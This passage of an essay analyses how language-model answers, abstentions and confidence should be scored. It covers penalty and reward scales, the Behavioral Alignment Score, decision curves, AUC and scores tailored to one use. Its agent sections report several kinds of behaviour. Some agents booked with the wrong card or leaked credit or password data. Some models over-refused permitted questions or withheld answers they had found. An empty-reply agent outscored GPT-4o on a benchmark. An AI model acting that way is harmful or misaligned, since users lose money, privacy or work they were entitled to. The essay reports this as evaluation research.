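| Reward-scale average | 0.802 | 0.775 |
| Penalty-scale average | 0.07 | 0.36 |

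The two models lead to different decisions only for users with thresholds between 0.5 and 0.99, who rely on the 99% model and ignore the other. The answers are right 80% of the time, so relying on them helps users with thresholds below 0.8 and harms those above it. These are the contributions of each group to the 99% model's lead:

| Users' thresholds | Reward scale | Penalty scale |
|---|---|---|
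| 0.5 to 0.8 | +0.045 | +0.117 |
| 0.8 to 0.99 | −0.018 | −0.409 |
| Total | +0.027 | −0.292 |

The same users gain and lose on both scales, but the amounts differ. Moving from the reward scale to the penalty scale divides each user's gains and losses by 1 − t, which multiplies them by 2 at a threshold of 0.5, by 20 for the planner and by 100 at 0.99. This change of units doesn't affect any one user's decisions, but it gives users with higher thresholds more weight in an average over users.

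An evaluator can't work out which units to use from a user's threshold, because it shows how bad an error is for that person compared with how good a correct answer is, but not whether they have more at stake than someone else. Using the reward scale means treating the difference between a correct and a wrong answer as equally large for everyone, while using the penalty scale means treating the difference between a correct answer and no answer that way.

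Either assumption could be true, depending on why the users' thresholds differ. Suppose that users who get no answer look it up elsewhere, and that they differ only in how much trouble this is. Then only the value of an abstention varies among them, so the reward scale fits. The porter and the planner benefit equally from a correct answer but differ in the harm from a wrong one, so the penalty scale fits them. Real users probably differ in both respects, so an evaluator would need to know more than their thresholds to combine their losses fairly.

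The spacing of the thresholds also involves an assumption. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, half of the users have a penalty below 1 and only 5% have one above 19. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show that averaging evenly over the logarithm of the odds gives the logarithmic score instead. Penalties between 1 and 10 then get as much weight as penalties between 10 and 100. This spacing seems no less neutral than an even spread over t.

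### The Behavioral Alignment Score on twelve models

Wu and colleagues tested 12 models, most of them from 2024 or 2025, on SimpleQA, on medical exam questions from MedQA and on competition mathematics problems from AIME. They asked each model to state its confidence along with its answer. These are five of the results:

| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA BAS | MedQA BAS | AIME BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
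| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.9% | −0.48 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 12.0% | −0.66 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Mistral Medium | 20.2% | −1.26 | 0.57 | −1.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | −2.97 | 0.57 | −3.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.9% | −3.86 | 0.48 | −5.01 |

All 12 models scored above zero on MedQA but below zero on SimpleQA, where, under this average, users would have done better with a model that never answers. More accurate models tended to have a higher BAS, but there were exceptions. GPT-oss-120b got fewer SimpleQA questions right than Llama 3.3 but had a much better BAS. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same accuracy and calibration error on SimpleQA, but Llama 3.3 gave more of its wrong answers with confidence close to 100%.

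Such answers have a large effect on BAS. Because the logarithm has no lower limit, Wu and colleagues reduce any confidence above 0.9999 to that figure, at which a wrong answer loses 8.2 points. More than half of this loss comes from thresholds above 0.99, which only 1% of the imagined users have. With a cap of 0.99, the same error would lose 3.6 points, so the choice of cap strongly affects how badly an overconfident model scores.

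Asking Llama 3.3 for three candidate answers with probabilities, and using the most probable one, raised its SimpleQA score from −2.97 to −0.25 with little change in accuracy. Using other questions to calibrate its stated confidence raised the score to 0.02. A model with 19.4% accuracy could get about the same score by stating 19.4% confidence every time. So calibration removed the heavy losses from overconfidence, but the model's confidence remained almost useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

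Wu and colleagues also tried weights that increase with the threshold, for safety-critical applications. DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3 and GPT-4o kept the same order on all three benchmarks. This is reassuring, but the researchers didn't try weights that favour users with low thresholds.

Wu and colleagues present BAS as the only measure in their comparison that can be derived from decisions, but Schervish's theorem shows that the Brier and logarithmic scores can be too. In the notation above, the weight for BAS is 1/(1 − t), so a threshold of 0.95 counts ten times as much as one of 0.5. Wu and colleagues defend severe penalties for overconfidence by arguing that excessive caution is often safer. Such penalties are reasonable for the planner, but they make BAS a questionable default for general use.

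### Levinstein's practical reading of the weights

Philosophers face a similar choice when they measure the accuracy of beliefs. Epistemic utility theorists treat accuracy as valuable in itself, and most of their arguments work only if the measure is strictly proper. The plain distance between a belief and the truth, a natural-seeming alternative, gives absurd results. Levinstein imagines drawing one ball from an urn that contains a red, a green and a blue ball. Someone who gives each colour a probability of 0 is off by a total of 1, while someone who gives each a probability of 1/3 is off by 4/3, so the sensible beliefs get the worse score.

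Levinstein proposes measuring a belief by the practical loss a person can expect from acting on it. The weight on a threshold is then the probability of facing a decision with that threshold, multiplied by the expected stakes. In his umbrella example, Alice loses 1 if she carries an umbrella in the rain, 2 if she carries it on a dry day, 4 if it rains and she has none, and nothing otherwise. She should take the umbrella if the chance of rain is above 2/5. Doubling all the losses doubles the weight on this threshold but leaves the threshold itself at 2/5.

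This explains why the measure should be strictly proper. A person who might face a decision at any threshold must give every threshold some weight, and by Schervish's theorem the resulting rule is strictly proper. It also gives people a reason to prefer one proper rule to another. A homeowner should care whether the chance of a fire is 1% or 0.01%, because that affects how much insurance is worth buying. The difference between one in a million and one in ten million wouldn't change what they do, so even the logarithmic score isn't quite right for them.

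The choice of scoring rule can change which source of information a person should prefer. Suppose Alice thinks her team has a 50% chance of having won. She can either find out who pitched, which would move her estimate to 75% or 25%, or take a 20% chance of learning the result. Finding out who pitched has the better expected Brier score (0.1875 against 0.2, where lower is better), but the 20% chance has the better expected logarithmic score (about 0.55 against 0.56, where lower is also better). Levinstein notes that the same reversal can occur between an adviser who is always moderately informative and one who is occasionally certain.

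I find this reading convincing for one person, whose utilities put all their decisions on a common scale. But Levinstein assumes such a scale, and an evaluator who averages over the porter and the planner doesn't have one. We can use his argument to understand what the weights should represent, but not to set them for a group of strangers. He also expects the weights to differ between propositions, since people bet on rain more often than on whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand. Counting every question equally in a benchmark leaves out these differences too.

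### Plotting the scores instead

If one model scores at least as high as another at every threshold, its average is at least as high however the thresholds are weighted. Levinstein compares two calibrated forecasters, one who always states 80% or 20% and another who always states 60% or 40%. The first has the better expected score on every strictly proper rule. If two models' curves cross, which one has the higher average depends on the weights, so the choice between them has to depend on how the model will be used.

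If a model's answers stay the same as the penalty for wrong answers changes, plotting its score against the penalty gives a straight line. The line starts at the model's accuracy and falls by its share of wrong answers for each extra point of penalty. A model with more correct answers than another and no more wrong ones scores higher at every penalty. If it has more correct answers but also more wrong ones, it scores higher only until the lines cross, as o4-mini did against GPT-5-mini.

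When answers come with a stated confidence, the threshold determines which ones are accepted, so the curves can bend and cross more than once. On a plot, the two models with eight right answers out of ten would tie up to a threshold of 0.5, the 99% model would lead between 0.5 and 0.8, and the 50% model would lead from 0.8 to 0.99. No choice of units changes which model leads at a given threshold. An evaluator who knows that all the users have thresholds above 0.8 can choose the 50% model without deciding how to compare one user's losses with another's.

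Moon uses a version of this plot for models that have been told a threshold. It shows the accuracy of the answers a model gives against the stated threshold, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. A model is better than never answering only above the line. On the reward scale, its advantage is

coverage × (accuracy of the answers given − t).

For example, a model that answers 40% of the planner's questions and gets 98% of those right has an advantage of 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012. On the penalty scale this becomes 0.24, because that scale multiplies the planner's gains and losses by 20.

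A risk-coverage curve leaves out the thresholds. The evaluator sorts the answers by confidence and plots the error rate among the answers given as coverage increases. In the example of 1,000 questions from the previous section, the error rate is 2% at 40% coverage, 14% at 70%, 26% at 90% and 33% when the model answers everything. The planner does best at 40% coverage and the porter at 90%, but to reach those points they need to know which stated confidence to use as a cutoff, and the curve doesn't show this. It depends only on the order of the answers, so a model that claims near certainty for all of them can still have an excellent curve.

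The area under the risk-coverage curve has the same weakness. It was 0.75 for Llama 3.3 and 0.74 for Mistral Medium on SimpleQA, although their BAS differed by 1.7 points.

### Curves in medicine and weather forecasting

Doctors have a well-established version of the score-against-penalty plot, called decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006. As *Decision curve analysis revisited* explains, the threshold depends on how a doctor or patient compares the harm of treating a healthy person with the benefit of treating a sick one, and it varies from person to person. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the formula for net benefit, which amounts to

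(sick people treated − w × healthy people treated) / everyone tested,

where w is t/(1 − t). This is the penalty scale, with w in place of L. The chart also includes lines for treating everyone and treating no one, which correspond to a model that always answers and one that never does.

In a made-up example, 20 of 100 patients are ill, and a test flags 18 of them along with 27 healthy people. At a threshold of 10%, w is 1/9 and the test has a net benefit of 0.15, compared with 0.11 for treating everyone. At a threshold of 2%, the figures are about 0.17 and 0.18, so treating everyone would be better than using the test.

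The evenly weighted average of net benefit over all thresholds has the same formula as BAS, with illness in place of a correct answer, so it raises the same problem. Flores and colleagues object that patients may agree on the value of survival but disagree about the burden of treatment. That burden also falls on the sick people whom treatment helps, so the benefit of treating them varies from patient to patient, but averaging net benefit treats it as constant. The Brier score allows for this variation because it holds the harm of missing the disease constant while the burden of treatment varies. Flores and colleagues acknowledge that their argument requires treatment to be equally burdensome for sick and healthy people.

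In medicine, Melissa Assel and colleagues criticized the Brier score in 2017 for averaging over thresholds that no doctor would consider plausible. Flores and colleagues accept this criticism and average only over a plausible range. They tested the method on predictions of breast cancer, for which guidelines variously recommend preventive treatment above a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. A model they had adapted to a 2% threshold had the worst Brier score over all thresholds, at 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for the others. But between 1.66% and 3% it had the lowest loss, at 0.000545 compared with 0.000662. An evaluator of language models could do the same for a group of users whose thresholds are roughly known, though someone would still have to choose the range.

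In weather forecasting, the threshold comes from the cost of taking precautions and the loss from being unprepared. If gritting a road costs £2,000 and ice on an ungritted road causes £20,000 of damage, the council should grit when the chance of ice is above 10%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes the score at one threshold in terms of this cost and loss. A false alarm costs the council £2,000, and a missed frost costs it £18,000 more than gritting would have. That ratio of 1 to 9 corresponds to the 10% threshold.

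A cost-loss curve shows the average expense for every such ratio. The area under it is the Brier score or half of it, depending on the units. Weighting the area by 1/(t(1 − t)) gives the logarithmic score. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) checked the logarithmic case in a simulated betting game by comparing an ideal forecaster with several methods of combining forecasts. For each method, the weighted area between its curve and the ideal forecaster's matched its shortfall on the logarithmic score to four decimal places.

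At high thresholds, a few errors can move a plotted curve a long way. On a test of 1,000 questions, one extra wrong answer at a threshold of 0.99 lowers the score by about 0.1 points on the penalty scale. Two curves that cross only at high thresholds may therefore have crossed by chance.

### Hand's complaint about the ROC curve

Researchers often summarise confidence with the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The ROC curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the confidence threshold falls. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half.

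The statistician David Hand objected in 2009 that AUC weights thresholds differently for different models. As Flores and colleagues explain his result, a calibrated model's AUC comes from its average loss across users whose thresholds follow the model's own confidence levels. Suppose each of the two calibrated forecasters above uses its two confidence levels equally often. The one who states 80% or 20% has an AUC of 0.8, based on the losses of users with thresholds of 0.8 and 0.2, while the one who states 60% or 40% has an AUC of 0.6, based on users with thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4. AUC ranks these two correctly, but a model's confidence levels are unrelated to how much harm an error does, so AUC could favour the wrong model when curves cross. Hand proposed using the same distribution of thresholds for every model, though Flores and colleagues doubt that practitioners could justify its exact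 shape.

Defenders of AUC reply that Hand's result depends on how people choose their cut-offs. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) argues that a measure reflects both the users' costs and the method they use to set a cut-off. If users take stated confidence at face value and their costs are spread evenly, the expected loss is the Brier score. *Technical Note* (2011) considers a model whose confidence levels are evenly spaced between 0 and 1. If a is the share of right answers, its expected loss is

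2a(1 − a)(1 − AUC) + 1/3 − a(1 − a).

For a given a, the loss falls steadily as AUC rises, and the thresholds have the same weights for every model. This answers Hand's charge of inconsistency in that case, but it helps less with language models because they rarely spread their confidence evenly and they differ in accuracy. Two models can have the same AUC even if one gets 10% of questions right and the other gets 90% right.

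Flores and colleagues defend AUC for a different kind of decision, in which a scarce resource limits the number of positive choices, such as filling intensive-care beds. If the removal firm has time to phone only ten building managers, it can rank the answers by certainty and check the ten least certain lift capacities. But the planner's decision to send a crew without checking depends on how likely the answer is to be right, which AUC doesn't measure.

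## The case for scores built for one use

Error penalties, whether fixed or stated, treat every wrong answer to a question alike, although some wrong answers do far more harm than others. An evaluator who knows how people will use the answers can drop the categories of correct, wrong and abstention and score each possible reply by its consequences.

Suppose a passenger lift can carry either 8 people or 6, and a model assigns a 70% probability to 8 and 30% to 6. A correct answer scores 1 and an abstention scores 0. Answering 8 when the limit is 6 scores −20, because people overload the lift. Answering 6 when the limit is 8 scores −0.2, because some people wait for a second trip.

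| Reply | Limit is 8 (70%) | Limit is 6 (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "8 people" | 1 | −20 | −5.3 |
| "6 people" | −0.2 | 1 | +0.16 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best reply is "6 people", even though it is probably wrong. No single threshold can lead a model to give it, because when every error gets the same penalty, the more probable answer always has the higher expected score. Raising the threshold can only make the model switch from 8 to "I don't know".

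With these costs, the model should answer 6 when the chance that the limit is 8 is below about 83%, abstain between 83% and 95%, and answer 8 above 95%. It should therefore abstain at 90%, even though it should answer at 70%, because at 90% answering 6 would probably cause a needless second trip and answering 8 is still too dangerous.

The general rule is to work out the expected utility of every possible reply, including an abstention, and give the reply with the highest. If P(y) is the probability that the truth is y, and u(r, y) is the value of reply r when the truth is y, then

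expected utility of r = Σ P(y) u(r, y),

where the sum runs over all the possible truths.

This rule needs many more numbers than a threshold does. With k possible truths, the table has to score k answers and an abstention under each truth, so it has k(k + 1) entries. Adding the same amount to every reply's value under one truth doesn't change which reply is best, and neither does changing the unit. That leaves k² − 1 numbers that affect the decision, which is 3 for the lift and would be 99 if the lift had ten possible limits.

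It is also uncomfortable to reward a model for stating a limit that it believes is probably false. The advice "Let in no more than 6 people" would lead to the same behaviour and be safe under either limit, but a grader who compares replies with the plate in the lift might mark it wrong or count it as an abstention.

### Checking and the threshold

Even if all errors are equally bad, the threshold depends on what the user does with the answer. Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix a bug and tests every fix at a cost of v. A correct fix is then worth 1 − v, a wrong one −v and an abstention 0. Putting these into the formula for the threshold gives

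t = v / ((1 − v) + v) = v.

If another programmer installs the fix untested and an error causes harm H, the usual formula, t = H/(1 + H), gives the threshold. With v = 0.05 and H = 19, the threshold for the same request is 0.05 for the first programmer and 0.95 for the second.

This assumes that testing catches every error. If testing misses one wrong fix in ten, and a missed error still means a loss of 19, the first programmer loses an average of 0.05 + 0.1 × 19 = 1.95 on a wrong fix, and the threshold rises from 0.05 to about 0.67. To judge how cautious a coding model should be, an evaluator therefore has to know how good its users' tests are.

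The threshold also depends on what happens after an abstention. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, express the costs of an error, an abstention and a delay in dollars. In one of their examples, a hospital that uses a model to take medical notes might lose over $100 per error but only $1 per minute of delay. An online shop's search engine might lose $1 per error, but it could lose customers over a tenth of a second. If running costs and delay don't matter, their framework implies that a model should answer when its chance of being right is above

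t = 1 − (cost of an abstention) / (cost of an error).

Suppose an error costs $333 and a model that abstains passes the question to a doctor. If the doctor's time costs $50, the confidence threshold for answering is 0.85. At night, when finding a doctor might cost $200, the threshold falls to 0.40.

### Hedges, partial answers and questions

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks hedged answers separately from unhedged ones, but a three-outcome score has no category for hedged answers. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes abstention as a spectrum that includes expressing uncertainty and giving conflicting conclusions. For example, a model might say it can't answer and then suggest a possible answer. The paper represents this spectrum with a number between 0 for a full answer and 1 for a full abstention, and leaves the system's designer to decide how to calculate it.

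The value of a hedge depends on the user. A wrong answer that begins "I would guess" does little harm to someone who then checks it, but as much harm as an unhedged one to someone who ignores the warning. A partial answer about capacity, such as "between 6 and 8 people", may be enough for a group of five but useless for a group of seven.

Clarifying questions are another case. Suppose a building has two lifts with different limits, and the model knows both limits but not which lift the user means. A guess has a 50% chance of being right. With 1 point for a right answer and a penalty of 19 for a wrong one, guessing is worth −9 on average. If the delay from asking the user takes 0.1 off the value of a right answer, asking is worth 0.9. Even if the penalty for a wrong answer is only 0.1, asking is better unless the delay takes off more than 0.55. A three-outcome score would count the question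 as an abstention and give the model the same points as if it had given up.

### Actions by agents

The range of outcomes is wider still for agents, which are models that use tools such as web browsers to carry out tasks. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks. They point out that web-agent benchmarks give zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card details online. They also found in their logs that some agents had booked flights with the wrong card.

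An instruction to be careful can also lower accuracy. AssistantBench, one of the nine benchmarks, tells agents not to guess, and this made some models less accurate. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, sometimes found the right information but didn't answer because it was uncertain whether it had enough.

In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that agents need a higher standard than chatbots because many of their actions are hard to undo. If a manager tells an agent to "give Sarah a bonus", the agent may not know which Sarah, how much or why. They want the agent to pause before making the payment, then ask for the missing details, make one limited check or hand the task to a person. Many benchmarks reward an agent for guessing the missing details correctly, and some reward doing nothing. They cite a finding that an agent that returned empty replies scored 38% on τ-bench,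 a customer-service test, and beat GPT-4o.

In their own preliminary test, on 144 scenarios, software that can block an agent's next action stopped between 87.5% and 91% of hazardous actions and left between 75% and 92% of authorised scenarios usable. Someone who knows how much harm each kind of error does can judge whether that is a good trade. Suppose the software blocks 90% of hazardous actions and 15% of legitimate ones, and one action in a hundred is hazardous. It is then worth using only if a hazardous action does more than 16.5 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate one. That is very likely for a payroll system but not for one that sorts search results.

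Two numbers may still be too few. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tested whether agents send passwords and other sensitive information to the wrong place, and whether they still finish genuine tasks. Restrictive policies could reduce leaks by making agents less willing to act, while an explicit check of the destination could improve both results. But agents that avoided a phishing site rarely went on to finish the task through a trusted site. A useful score would give more points for doing so than for stopping.

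### The Distributional Correctness Score

Thomas Burns of the company Aleph Alpha proposed a different addition to the three outcomes in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*. His Distributional Correctness Score, or DCS, uses the probabilities that a model gives to all the options on a multiple-choice question, including "I don't know". If p is the probability on the correct option, w the total on the wrong ones and i the probability on "I don't know", then

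DCS = (a × p − b × w) × (1 − i).

The evaluator chooses the weights a and b, which both default to 1. With these defaults, the score runs from −1 for certainty in a wrong answer, through 0 for complete abstention, to 1 for certainty in the right answer.

In Burns's example, two models both assign a 40% probability to the correct option. One puts 59% on wrong options and 1% on "I don't know", and scores (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99, or about −0.19. The other puts 21% on wrong options and 39% on "I don't know", and scores (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61, or about +0.12. Both have the same accuracy, because the correct option is the most probable one for each.

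Most of this difference comes from the first bracket. With the default weights, it equals the average net score the model would get if it picked its reply at random according to its probabilities. The second bracket moves the result towards zero as the probability on "I don't know" rises.

Burns tested six small models on 12 benchmarks. On half of the benchmarks, every model had a negative DCS. The highest DCS was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, where its accuracy was about 68%. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Mistral 7B's most probable option was right about as often as it was wrong, which gave a net score of almost zero. Its DCS was −0.34 because it gave much more probability to the wrong options overall.

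DCS is less useful as a target for a model to maximise. If the model believes its best answer has probability P of being right and keeps probability i on "I don't know", its expected DCS is at most

(1 − i)² × ((a + b)P − b).

When P is above b/(a + b), this is highest at i = 0, with everything on the best answer. Below that, the model does best to put everything on "I don't know" and score zero. A model that maximises DCS would therefore always put everything on one option, and its DCS would be the same as an ordinary score with an error penalty of b/a. So the extra detail in DCS helps to describe current models but would disappear if developers optimised for it.

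Burns deliberately didn't make DCS a proper scoring rule. He argues that factual questions have fixed answers, so it is meaningless to want a model to report how often each option is correct. This argument is weak because a lift's limit is fixed too, yet the user still needs to know how likely the model is to be right about it. DCS also adds all the wrong options together, so in the lift example it would favour 8 or "I don't know", but never 6.

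### Asking users and measuring results

All these proposals need numbers. The most direct way to get a threshold is to ask users how likely an answer must be to be correct before they would prefer it to "I don't know". If their figure is close to 100%, a small error in it changes the penalty a lot. It may be easier to ask how many correct answers would make up for one wrong answer, since that number is the penalty.

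Researchers don't appear to have asked chatbot users either question. Zellinger and Thomson's proposal comes closest. They define the price of an error as what someone would pay to avoid it, and the price of an abstention in the same way, but they don't report asking anyone what they would pay.

An evaluator can also measure how replies affect people's work. In *Know What Not To Know* (2023), 108 people labelled sentences about jackets and laptops while a computer suggested labels or abstained. They did significantly worse with wrong suggestions than when the computer abstained, but correct suggestions weren't significantly better than abstentions. The penalty for a wrong answer would be the loss from a wrong suggestion divided by the gain from a correct one, both measured against abstention. The gain here is too uncertain to give a precise figure, but the result suggests a high penalty for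 people who can do the task themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot a question they can't answer may gain much more from a correct reply.

In an essay on OpenAI's preprint, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued that users want confident answers to any question, and that the business incentives of consumer AI conflict with reducing hallucinations. According to *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*, he thinks users could soon leave ChatGPT if it admitted ignorance even 30% of the time.

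That figure illustrates an argument and doesn't come from a survey or an experiment. People might plausibly leave a chatbot that often declined to answer if a rival never did, but their reaction would also depend on which answers they lost. If only a tenth of the withheld answers would have been right, a user with a penalty of 1 would be much better off without them. The user might not realise this, because they would never see the errors the model avoided. Whether people keep using a product is therefore poor evidence of how much its errors harm them.

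### Recorded costs, expert rubrics and tailored rules

Businesses can sometimes estimate the cost of errors from records. Zellinger and Thomson do this for medical diagnosis, using American malpractice data. They assume an average payout of about $500,000, one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses and one error per 100 diagnoses, and they attribute two thirds of lawsuits to real errors. This gives

$500,000 × (2/3 × 1/100,000) / (1/100) ≈ $333 per error.

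They also give a rounder figure of about $1,000. If an abstention costs $50, the two estimates give thresholds of 0.85 and 0.95.

Experts can set the numbers instead. In HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, each question has its own rubric, a list of criteria that gain or lose points. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a question from an emergency doctor about a rise in cardiac arrests. One serious error would be claiming that the drug vasopressin should replace epinephrine. HealthBench also covers some replies that aren't simply correct answers, abstentions or wrong answers. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that its criteria include whether a model signals uncertainty and asks clarifying questions when it should.

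HealthBench subtracts the points a reply loses from the points it earns, then divides by the total positive points available. In a made-up example with 20 positive points available, a reply earns 15 but loses 8 for a dangerous claim, so it scores 7/20, or 0.35. An empty reply scores 0. The dangerous reply would score below the empty one only if it lost more than 15 points for the claim. Negative points therefore don't guarantee that a harmful reply scores below an abstention.

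*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version that gives credit for avoiding each error and adds those points to the denominator. If the dangerous claim is the only possible error in the example, an empty reply would score 8/28 (about 0.29) and the dangerous reply 15/28 (about 0.54). The replies keep the same order, but the question's weight in the overall average changes.

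A third approach keeps the model's probabilities separate from how the user values each outcome. In *Tailored scoring rules for probabilities*, Johnstone, Jose and Winkler (2011) designed scoring rules for a decision maker who asks an expert for a probability. Their rules encourage honest reports and reward the expert for the kind of precision that helps with the decision. A simple way to get honest reports is to set the expert's score equal to the decision maker's gain from acting on the report. A false report then can't lead to an action that the expert expects to be better.

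In the lift example, a model would report 70% for 8 people and 30% for 6, and software would use the scoring table to tell users that at most 6 people should get in. The model gets +1 if the limit is 6 and −0.2 if it is 8. It can't raise its expected score by misreporting its probabilities, and the user still gets the safer advice. This rule is only weakly proper, because reporting 60% for 8 people would lead to the same action and the same points. An evaluator who also wants to distinguish 60% from 70% would need to combine it with a rule such as the Brier score.

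### Objections

Even experts often disagree about how bad an error is. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because people set its weights without a transparent reason for ranking one point above another, so different questions may follow different standards. *GAPS* generates its own criteria from clinical guidelines. That gives better grounds for calling a treatment wrong, but someone still has to decide how much worse the wrong treatment is than no advice.

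However, many disagreements about costs don't change the decision. In the lift example, saying 6 is the best reply whenever overloading the lift costs more than 1.8, so an engineer who puts that cost at 5 and one who puts it at 500 would choose the same reply. The smaller cost, that of an unnecessary second trip, matters more here, because the model should abstain if it exceeds about 0.43.

Zellinger and Thomson make a similar point about choosing models. On difficult mathematics problems, reasoning models were the better choice once an error cost more than one cent, if delay didn't matter. When delay cost $10 per minute, that threshold rose to $10 per error, still far below their estimate of the cost of a medical error. An evaluator can therefore try a range of costs, as doctors do with net-benefit curves, and argue only about the ones that change the result.

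The difference between an operator's losses and a user's is harder to deal with. The operator is the organisation that deploys the model, and Zellinger and Thomson define their prices by what the operator would pay. On their malpractice figures, only one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit. The other 1,499 cost the hospital nothing in this calculation, however much they harm patients. Abstentions can have the opposite effect, since a cautious reply may suit the user but lose the operator money if the user leaves.

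Defenders can reply that an evaluator should publish one result based on the operator's losses and another based on the user's. This would reveal the conflict, but developers would still have a reason to favor the operator's result, since operators usually choose and pay for the model. Laws that make operators pay for more of the harm would bring their losses closer to the user's.

The last objection is that results can't be compared if every hospital and removal firm has its own table of penalties, and that a developer could pick the table that suits its model. Publishing the shares of correct answers, errors and abstentions is no longer enough, because readers also need to know what kind of errors the model made. The remedy is to publish the model's replies. Kapoor and colleagues released the logs of all their agents' runs, so a reader who thinks a leaked card number is a thousand times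 worse than an unfinished task can rescore them. Rescoring the runs takes far more work than changing one penalty, and most buyers would still want a common score alongside the tailored one.

### Hidden scores that depend on the context

A model that is always told the penalties never has to judge the stakes for itself. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a closed rubric with scores suited to each context could test this skill, but warn that assessing different harms is difficult.

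Such a test could use the porter and the planner from the beginning. The model gets the same question about a goods lift twice, once from a porter who will read the plate and once from a planner whose crew won't. The prompts don't mention points, but the evaluator uses a penalty of 0.1 for the first and 19 for the second. These are the expected scores for a model that is 70% sure of the limit:

| Model's behaviour | Porter | Planner | Average |
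|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 0.67 | −5 | −2.17 |
| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers only the porter | 0.67 | 0 | 0.34 |

The question is the same in both versions, so a difference in behaviour can't come from a difference in knowledge. A model that uses the same cut-off for everyone can't match the third row.

Hidden penalties can be fair even though a developer can't know whether the evaluator chose 5 or 19, because at 70% confidence any penalty above 2.33 makes abstaining the better choice. The evaluator can use only pairs where almost everyone would agree whether each user's penalty is above or below that threshold, and then compare how often the model answers in each version. Some pairs should include harmless requests that sound dangerous. Otherwise a model could do well by abstaining whenever it sees an alarming word, much like models that refuse safe requests because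 they resemble unsafe ones.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that an organisation's policy should determine which of an agent's actions have a high impact, and that the model shouldn't guess this from the wording of a request. That is safer for a payroll system, because the firm knows in advance which tools can move money. A general chatbot has no such list of what its users might do with an answer, so it has to judge the stakes from what they tell it.

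## Whether language models act on a penalty they are told

A stated penalty is useful only if it changes which questions the model answers. Suppose the removal firm puts a threshold of 0.95 in its system message, but the model answers the same questions it would have answered anyway. The instruction then doesn't protect the planner, and an evaluator who states four different penalties learns no more than they would by scoring one set of answers under each penalty.

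According to Moon, a model needs to do three things to follow a stated threshold: treat abstaining as an available reply, form a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compare that estimate with the threshold.

An instruction that mentions a threshold also permits the model to abstain, and that permission alone may make it abstain more, whatever the threshold is. A rise in abstention therefore doesn't show that the model acted on the threshold. To find out whether it did, an evaluator has to run the test with at least two different thresholds and compare the results.

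A model can abstain more often at higher thresholds, as it should, without picking out the questions it is likely to get wrong. Suppose a model would get 60% of questions right and abstains at random, on half of them at a threshold of 0.5 and on 90% at 0.9. The answers it still gives are right only 60% of the time. At a threshold of 0.9, where the penalty is 9, it loses an average of 0.3 points per question, while never answering would lose nothing.

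A flat abstention rate can be correct, because a model with full confidence in some answers and none in the rest should abstain on the same questions at 0.5 as at 0.9.

### Stated points in multiple-choice tests

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025), the source of the "risk-informing" prompts mentioned earlier, tested six models on four-option multiple-choice questions. The models were two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The questions came from MedQA (medical licensing exams), MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The prompt stated the points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, and asked the model to score as high as possible.

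In the strictest of the four main settings, a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, for a threshold of 0.89. These are the average scores per question across the six models:

| Prompt | MedQA | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points not stated | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 |
| Points stated | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 |
| Points stated, three steps in one prompt | −0.60 | −0.39 | −3.43 |
| Points stated, three separate prompts | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 |
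| Always refusing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Telling the models the scoring rule helped a little, but they still scored far lower than if they had refused every question. In an extreme test on GPQA, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could lower the score but never raise it. The models refused only 6% to 42% of the questions.

The models could do the necessary reasoning, though. When Wu and colleagues removed the question and offered the same points for a bet on one of four boxes, the models refused the bet 93% to 99% of the time. The researchers concluded that the models have the separate skills but fail to combine them, so the researchers split the task into answering the question, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. Putting the steps in one prompt didn't reliably help, but using a separate prompt for each step did.

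Two replies that started from 95% confidence and a penalty of 8 show what went wrong. In one, the model calculated that answering was worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points, and answered. In the other, the model judged that the possible loss outweighed the possible gain because the penalty was large, without multiplying either by its probability.

Separate prompts lowered scores when the penalty for a wrong answer was small. With 8 points for a correct answer and a loss of 1 for a wrong one, a model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 0.11. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model should never refuse. The models still refused some questions, and on GPQA the average score, as a share of the maximum, fell from 0.40 with a single prompt to 0.36 with separate ones.

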